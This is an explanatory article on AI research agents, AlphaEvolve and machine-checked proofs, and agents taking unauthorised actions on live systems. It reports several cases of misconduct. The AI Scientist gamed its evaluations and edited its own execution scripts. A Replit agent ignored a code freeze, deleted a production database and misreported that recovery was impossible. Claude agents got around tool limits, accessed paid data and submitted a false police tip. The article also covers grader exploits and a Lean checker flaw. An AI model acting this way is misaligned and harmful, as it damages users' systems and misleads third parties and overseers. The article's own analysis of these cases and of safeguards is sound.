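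People also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit any text or code. The researchers argue that without this selection the system would have produced the same three papers among others, at a higher total cost. This is a good argument that the system can write such a paper, but it doesn't show how often it does. One selection criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, so people had already done a part of the evaluation that reviewers can hardly do from a manuscript alone.

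### A reviewer that accepts too much

Lu and colleagues report that the Automated Reviewer predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers. They measured this by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The table compares the Automated Reviewer's results on ICLR papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, with results from a 2021 experiment on the consistency of human reviewers at another conference.

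| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

The Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers have the same average but make opposite kinds of errors. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from another conference with its own acceptance rate. The conference had accepted 44% of the 2025 papers in the sample, while the rates in the table imply that the Automated Reviewer would have accepted about two thirds. A reviewer this lenient is a poor filter for a system that can write papers in bulk.

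The main evidence that The AI Scientist is improving is that the same reviewer gave higher scores to papers written with newer models and to papers based on more experiments. But the reviewer grades the manuscript, so clearer writing could raise the scores even if the research were no better.

### Old ideas labelled as new

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the first version in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They gave it a template for a film recommendation program and two ideas for reducing the energy such programs use, and it proposed ten more. Its literature search classified all twelve ideas as new, but one was micro-batching, a well-known way to train a model on small portions of data. Another was e-fold cross-validation, which the researchers had supplied and which already appeared by that exact name in papers listed on Semantic Scholar.

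Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. In the e-fold experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings but ran only one. It also failed to rerun the standard method, so its paper wrongly presented e-fold as superior. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one paper still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven but missed the most serious faults. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, of which human reviewers had accepted five.

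Each paper required about $6 in model fees and 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues used one template, one small dataset and GPT-4o, so the failure rates they reported are weak evidence about later versions.

For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for earlier work resembling 50 AI-generated research documents. They confirmed plagiarism in 24% of the documents, including three of ten showcased papers by The AI Scientist. According to Beel's research group, the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), the system's developers replied that many of the missing citations were omissions common among human authors.

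This reply is a better defense against the charge of unusual misconduct than against the charge of missing novelty. If a paper's method matches an older one, the method is not new, even if people often forget to cite their sources too. To learn whether the system is worse than people in this respect, experts would have to search just as hard for the sources of comparable human papers.

### Errors that reviewers cannot see

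Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested the second version of The AI Scientist on a task they invented, so no model could have seen it in training. The system had to find a hidden rule that sorts sequences of coloured shapes into two groups. They also tested Agent Laboratory, another research system.

In one experiment, The AI Scientist had to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test its method. The datasets had five levels of difficulty, which the researchers hid from the system. When the list showed the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of the system's choices came from the easiest level. Without those scores, 18% did, close to the 20% expected from random choice. The system evidently preferred datasets on which high scores looked achievable.

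In another experiment, the researchers randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. With 20% reversed, even a method that applied the correct rule would score only about 80%. Some papers reported higher scores. The systems had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had generated, and some of the papers did not disclose this. The systems had not trained on the test data.

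Both systems also chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the test data. Luo and colleagues took five experiments and swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training results had the worst test score. The systems still tended to choose experiments by test score. Researchers normally keep test data for a single final measurement, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose 20 methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each on its own 1,000 examples. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be nearly 73%.

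A paper that reports only the winner gives reviewers no sign of this. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether research contained such faults. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. They recommend that journals require code and logs for AI-generated papers. Code can also reveal changes to an experiment's conditions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reproduces edits that The AI Scientist made to its own execution scripts, in a restricted environment with fixed time limits.

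Later comparisons of papers with their code found similar problems. *ScientistOne* (2026) found no invented references among 159 in the second version's papers, but the described method matched the code in only 5 of 15 papers, partly because the files also contained code for tuning and record-keeping. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a paper claimed to use two established particle physics simulators but its code fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself. Both works promote competing systems, so their rankings deserve less weight than examples that anyone can check in the code.

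### How Kosmos keeps track of its evidence

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, links every statement in its reports to a source. Some of its developers had also built Robin, the system that proposed a drug for macular degeneration. Kosmos analyses existing data in fields from neuroscience to materials science.

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that earlier research agents lost coherence after a limited number of actions. Kosmos therefore divides the work among many short agent runs. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks, in which agents analyse the data or search the literature. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which the developers call a *structured world model*, and uses it to plan the next cycle.

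A Kosmos run can last 12 hours. The average run includes 166 data analyses, which produce 42,000 lines of code, and 36 literature searches, which cover 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports. Each statement cites either a paper or a *notebook*, a document that contains the code for an analysis and its output.

### What 79% accuracy means for a reader

The developers took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked scientists to check them. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They repeated the analysis in their own way or searched the literature themselves, then marked each statement as supported or refuted. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

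| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

This is a stricter test than checking whether a citation matches its claim. Some of the refuted statements may still be defensible, because two competent analysts can get different results from the same data, as happened with Robin's analysis of retinal cells.

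At this rate, a report with 34 statements would contain about seven false ones, and readers could not tell from the text which they were. Conclusions that depend on several statements are even less reliable. If a conclusion rests on two data analyses and a synthesis, and errors are independent, there is about a 42% chance that all three are right. The figure for synthesis is uncertain because it is based on only 19 statements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. But synthesis statements interpret the findings, so they are often the part of a report that readers most want to use.

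The links help least with these statements, as one of the developers' own examples shows. Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled, a state that protects the brain from injury. Its results closely matched a then unpublished human analysis, and both concluded that the brain was recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out an increase in the brain's production of nucleotides from scratch. But the data recorded only the amounts present at one moment, so they could not show how fast the brain was making anything. Mitchener and colleagues concede that this conclusion is not definitive. A reader who followed the links would have found correct measurements and might not have noticed that they could not support the claim.

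Checking also reduces the time saved. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one run did work that would have taken them 6.14 months. The developers calculated 4.1 months, assuming that a scientist takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis. Their calculation counts everything Kosmos read and ran, although an expert might have skipped much of it. Neither estimate subtracts the time needed to find the false statements.

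### Scientific reasoning in 25,000 runs

The evaluation of Kosmos covered its conclusions but not how it reached them. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents reason in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains. In some domains, such as molecular simulation and microscopy, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure. In others, it had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify dissolved metals or work out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses.

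Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in a sample of runs from the ReAct harness as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments to an answer. It then linked steps that depended on one another. A run contained ignored evidence, for example, if a result had no link to any later judgment. On 25 runs used to check the method, human experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of labels and with Claude on 95.7%.

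| Pattern | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| It made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of this compound had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but later blamed the mismatch on the simulation and submitted the ester as its answer.

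That is clearly bad reasoning, but the percentages are harder to interpret. Each is the share of runs in which a pattern occurs, so 68% does not mean that agents ignored most of their evidence. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on procedural tasks, which they generally did best, and in 60% of runs on hypothesis-driven tasks. An unused result is therefore often harmless, as when an agent lists a folder and needs only one of its files. The study also tested no human scientists, so it cannot show how often they would do the same.

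Better harnesses may not solve the problem. The choice between the two harnesses accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4%. The researchers did not test more elaborate harnesses, but Xin and colleagues cite a benchmark of 40 research tasks on which two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, beat every specialised research system tested. The newest model in this study dates from September 2025, and later models might reason better.

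### Whether a poor process makes a result unjustified

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". This leaves open whether something else can justify it. Suppose an agent guesses the structure of an unknown compound without testing the guess. If a chemist then makes a compound with that structure and its full set of spectra matches the unknown's, the chemist has good reason to accept the answer, regardless of how the agent reached it.

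The same holds for a computer-checked proof. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a related point about experiments, arguing that science suits AI because "nature is honest". But this helps only if someone runs a test that the claim could fail.

Without such a test, a reader has to judge a result mostly by the process that produced it. Repeating the analysis on the same data may not be enough. An agent that tests 100 false hypotheses on one dataset will find about five that pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A reader who sees only those five could repeat each calculation and get the same answer. To discover the problem, the reader needs either new data or a record of how many hypotheses the agent tested.

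The process also matters to anyone who plans to use the agent again, because one confirmed answer is little reason to trust the next. On the two hardest chemistry tasks, the chance that an agent succeeded on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues the opposite, that sustained success in deriving new results would itself be evidence that language models can reason scientifically. This is plausible if the record includes the failures. The seven discoveries in the Kosmos paper cannot settle the matter because the developers selected them as highlights.

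### Replicating published studies

Researchers *replicate* a study when they repeat its method on new data. Agents that could do this reliably would help check both human and AI-generated papers. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the Center for Open Science and several American universities, tested agents on 39 published studies in fields such as economics, psychology and sociology. Human teams had already tried to replicate one claim from each study. The claim held up in 20 studies and failed in 19, so an agent could not score well by always giving the same verdict.

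The agent reads the paper and searches the web for suitable new data. It then plans the analysis, runs it and decides whether the claim holds. A language model grades 3,128 checkpoints along the way by comparing the agent's work with human records or inspecting its logs. The final verdict can be checked directly against the human team's, without a language model's judgment. The table gives the results when agents had access to the replication code and translated it into Python where necessary.

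| Model | Found at least one correct data source | Score for running the analysis | Agreed with the human verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 12 of 19 | 95% | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 11 of 19 | 95% | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 19 | 80% | 24 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11 of 19 | 69% | 19 of 39 |

The best models found it easier to run the analysis than to reach the right conclusion. o3 also had the highest score for interpreting results, 94.5%, but reached the wrong verdict on a third of the studies. A grader that gives partial credit for each field of a report can therefore rate the report highly even if its conclusion is wrong. When GPT-5 had to write the code from the description of the method, its verdicts matched the human ones less often.

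Finding data was much harder. No model found all the required sources for more than 3 of the 19 studies in the search test, and only about 7% of the addresses that GPT-5 returned were correct. Nguyen and colleagues supplied the right data for the analysis, so failed searches did not affect the verdicts in the table. An agent that had to find its own data would probably do worse. The models are at least a year old. With only 39 studies, the gap of four between GPT-5 and o3 could easily be due to chance.

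The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. A claim passed if the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Too small a sample can miss a real effect, so an agent might disagree with the human team and be right. For about half of the studies, a better check would require another experiment with new participants, and no agent could find those data on the web.

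## AlphaEvolve and machine-checked proofs

Readers of a Kosmos report have to find its false statements themselves. In parts of mathematics and computing, a program can check for errors instead. It can test whether a method multiplies two matrices correctly, or whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A model can then make thousands of attempts without anyone having to read the failed ones.

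### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and a scoring program, and AlphaEvolve improves the starting program through many rounds of changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues, compares this process to natural selection.

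*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes one round of AlphaEvolve's search. AlphaEvolve draws programs from its store and gives them to a language model, which writes changes. The scoring program runs each new version and ranks the results, and AlphaEvolve adds the best correct versions to its store. The model has less freedom than a coding agent because fixed software controls what it sees and when its work is tested.

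Suppose the task is to place computing jobs on as few machines as possible, each with 10 gigabytes of memory. The jobs arrive one at a time and need 5, 7, 3 and 5 gigabytes. The store contains programs A and B. AlphaEvolve picks B, which has the better score, and the model proposes three changes to it.

| Program | Where it puts each job | Machines used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | On a new machine | 4 |
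| B | On the first machine with enough room | 3 |
| C (new) | On the machine with the most room | 3 |
| D (new) | On the machine with the least room that is still enough | 2 |
| E (new) | On machine 1, always | Invalid |

B and C put the 3-gigabyte job on the same machine as the first 5-gigabyte job, which leaves no room for the second 5-gigabyte job. D puts the 3-gigabyte job with the 7-gigabyte one and fills both machines exactly. E loads 20 gigabytes onto one machine, so the scoring program rejects it. D enters the store, and the next round will probably start from it.

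D isn't always better, though. If the jobs need 5, 7, 2, 3 and 3 gigabytes, B uses two machines and D uses three, so a useful scoring program would test many lists of jobs. AlphaEvolve also keeps more than just the top-scoring program, since one with a lower score may lead to a better one later. It can develop several populations of programs separately, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short and long ones.

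### What AlphaEvolve found

Google places jobs in its data centres using a rule that AlphaEvolve found. Google DeepMind reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, which would otherwise stand idle.

AlphaEvolve also found a new way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. The usual method needs 64, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix consists of four 2 by 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. *Strassen, minus one* points out that the saving recurs at every level when larger matrices are split into blocks. For n by n matrices, the number of operations then grows as about n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method. Theorists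 already knew of methods with much slower growth, about n^2.37, but those are impractical for matrices of ordinary size.

Google DeepMind first tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open math problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Tao and colleagues later extended the set to 67 problems. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several. An open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), has since matched or beaten AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The two systems ran under different conditions, but the result suggests that the method does not depend on Google's models.

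The goal in such problems is usually to find an object, such as an arrangement of points or a formula. A score is enough to show that one object is better than another, but showing that no better one exists requires a proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A very short example is:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
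```

The part before `:=` states that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which just applies `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem from Lean's library. Lean would reject the proof if it used `Nat.mul_comm` instead, because that theorem is about multiplication.

Longer proofs combine many such steps. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Most projects build on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that human experts have reviewed.

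In 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that this took 11 days and 13 million lines of code. The agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents were formalising a known result.

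### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

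Other people had already written the statement to be proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it to Mathlib, where specialists have since vetted it. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could make the task easier by rewording the statement.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) one day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

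In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes another check he ran with Claude Code on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a related family of functions. Rubinstein later confirmed a shortened proof of about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November.

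A competing proof shows how much time this kind of checking saves. Hours after Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Williams reported four days later that mathematicians were still working through it.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, ω, is the smallest number for which about n^ω operations are enough to multiply two n by n matrices when n is large. It must be at least 2, because the result has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 the best known methods had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.371.

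In early October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Human researchers soon proved the same bound in other ways, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an algorithm. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that ω cannot be lower, so it is exactly 9/4. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), an unnamed internal model wrote the 111-page paper.

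The second result was more surprising. One good algorithm is enough to show that ω is at most 9/4, but proving a lower bound requires ruling out every faster algorithm. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected proving any bound above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the central open problem of his field.

Maier outlines a proof by contradiction. An algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of compression would shrink these networks below the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such algorithm can exist.

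The paper proves that multiplying two n by n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. This bound is weak for small matrices. For 4 by 4 matrices it is 12, far below the 48 multiplications in AlphaEvolve's method, so a better method may still exist.

The Lean proof covers the exponent but not this bound for each size. It also covers only algorithms without division, which makes little difference because Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite fields. Go Check Yourself, a little-known site that audits proofs, reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it rebuilt the Lean code independently and that two checkers accepted it.

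### Why failed attempts matter less

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A failed proof wastes computing time, but the checker rejects it before anyone relies on it, so pass@k is the right measure here.

Failed attempts can still be expensive, and developers do not always disclose what they spend on them. In August OpenAI published ten AI-generated proofs and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Even if all ten proofs are correct, they do not show how often the model succeeds. More attempts may not help if they all fail for the same reason.

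The check also has to be much more reliable than the model. Suppose the check wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a thousand. If the model is right half the time, about one accepted answer in a thousand will be wrong, but if it is right only once in a thousand attempts, about half of the accepted answers will be wrong. A test suite like Bun's, which missed 19 defects, would be too weak for a search in which successes are this rare.

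### Errors in the check itself

A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will also keep any that score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Suppose AlphaEvolve has to find a function that is positive everywhere, and the scoring program tests it at 1,000 points. A function that falls below zero between two of those points could still get the highest score. Agents under evaluation have exploited their graders in similar ways. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and refining what they asked for before it reliably moved towards valid solutions.

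Proof checkers have had faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean that the security company found with GPT-5.6. When Lean extracted text from an impossibly distant position, its logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code gave the whole text. Together the two results imply that an empty string is not empty, a contradiction from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the trick was visible in Lean's list of the proof's axioms, which included an extra one for trusting compiled code. The Lean team fixed the bug within five days.

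The kernel also had bugs in 2026, and AI agents found some of them. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The proof does not rule out faults in the compiler that builds con-leche, so Breitner also produced a Rust version. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone told it to.

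### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, where zero is a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

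People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally restricted the theorem to n = 3, a valid proof would exist, but it would not prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

In October, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny shows how misleading definitions can make a file appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Some of these files pass every automatic check, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

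Reading the definitions behind a formal statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most complicated ones. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because it was already in Mathlib.

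### Importance and understanding

OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper contained a second major result that nobody at the company noticed, according to Faisal. One step implies that any circuit of simple logic gates for checking whether all items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Researchers had previously proved only that circuits for problems of this kind must grow at least in proportion to the input. Two outside computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, recognised what the step meant. Lean had verified the theorem behind it without indicating its importance, and Go Check Yourself later formalised the link to ordinary circuits.

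Mathematicians also value a proof for the ideas it gives them. Williams writes that the Riemann proof is too long and rough for them to judge yet how useful its ideas will be. Rubinstein has been preparing a readable guide with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims, but does not yet prove any of them in full.

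## Unauthorised actions on live systems

A live system is one that customers or staff are using. An agent's commands to it normally take effect as soon as the agent sends them, and no proof checker tests them first. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user told it to change nothing. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own agents had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, some of them run by US government agencies.

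### The Replit deletion

Replit sells a service in which an agent builds software from people's descriptions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs who sell business software, was trying it and posting about it. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the program. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a news report from The Register, reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

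On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database behind his live program. He said the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running unauthorised commands and wrote that it had "panicked". Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, which may have little to do with what caused the action. A log of the agent's commands would be better evidence, but it would show only what the agent did.

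The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked, according to a blog post by Vanlightly. Replit's documentation already described this feature, which returns a project and its database to an earlier checkpoint, according to The Stack. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started to rebuild the records by hand. He also had reason to doubt it because it had reportedly produced fake data and invented test results.

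Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He also acknowledged the problem with the code freeze. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reports that Replit then began to separate development and production databases and made rollbacks safer. Most details of the agent's behaviour come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Masad's reply confirms the main facts.

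Agents have destroyed work in other settings too. Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out. During the Bun rewrite in May 2026, an agent discarded uncommitted work, which version control could not restore. The loss must have been small because the run had only just begun, but the same command could have destroyed hours of work later on.

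### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases from both tests and everyday work by the company's staff. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the cases were found in a review of the models' activity that began in July.

Anthropic sorts the cases into four categories: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed restricted or paid data, or got around limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages. In one case, Claude queried a state agency's paid database without paying while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project.

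Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and says that, to its knowledge, no case involved customer data. Outsiders can hardly check these claims because it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Anthropic also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". It moved some public tests offline and stopped running others. This protects other people's websites but prevents Anthropic from testing its agents on live sites, which have conditions that copied sites lack.

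### A false tip about a murder

The best-documented case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article, reconstructs it from the company's report and police statements. The model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and any "destructive" submission, but did not forbid submitting forms in general.

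One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. Haiku wrote that it might have information, adding "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report says it did so on 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

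Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine or ten to report it, so a monitor that noticed the submission the same night would have helped much more than a faster technical review. The police had little chance of finding the tip themselves, because they did not know that an AI model had written one. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police located it in the site's records only after Anthropic called.

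Anthropic believes Haiku was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, and it matters for deciding how to train the model. But a detective who spent a day looking for a witness who did not exist would have lost that time either way.

### Where the safeguards were missing

The Replit agent was able to delete the live database because it had access to it. Its work on the development version did not require that access. An agent without it might have ignored Lemkin's instructions just as often, but it would have damaged only a test copy.

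The code freeze was also only an instruction in the model's prompt. Software teams can enforce a freeze by setting their systems to refuse changes, which works even if someone forgets the rule. A rule in a prompt depends on the model applying it every time. The same was true of OpenAI's rule that Operator should ask before buying something. Haiku's instructions had a further weakness because they left the model to judge what counted as "destructive".

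Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Better instructions to stay inside the simulation might not have helped, because the instructions described the environment wrongly.

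The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access when testing it. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Both sets of tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do the same.

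Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Persistence is often useful, as when the lighthouse agent in the ReAct example found its answer by trying another title after a failed search. But a demand for payment or a refusal of access, unlike a missing article, usually means that the owner does not want the agent to continue. The model receives both kinds of failure as text reporting that an action failed, and it has to tell them apart.

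### Restricting what an agent can do

Separate test and production systems would have prevented the Replit deletion. The agent works on a copy with its own database, and someone checks the finished changes before moving them to the live system. The company has to pay for the test system and keep it similar enough to the live one that test results apply to both. Copying real customer data into the test system creates a privacy risk, while invented data may not reveal the same bugs. People also have to verify that the separation works. For example, if a test should have no internet access, they can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the agent starts.

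Narrow permissions limit the damage on systems that an agent really needs to use. A database administrator could create an account for the agent and give it only these rights:

```
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON customers TO agent;
```

The agent can now read the customer table and add rows to it. If it tries to delete the table, the database blocks the attempt, however the model interprets its instructions. The agent also cannot correct a misspelt name, because changing an existing row requires a separate right. Someone has to work out which rights each task needs, and may be tempted to grant all of them so that the agent stops failing. The agent may also try another route after being blocked, so the settings files it can read must not contain the password for an account with more rights.

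Permissions offer less protection on public websites. Anyone could submit the form on the Philadelphia police site, so there were no account permissions to restrict. Anthropic's harness could have blocked every form, but many sites use forms for harmless things such as searches. A list of approved sites would have been safer, but it would have defeated the purpose of testing on random pages.

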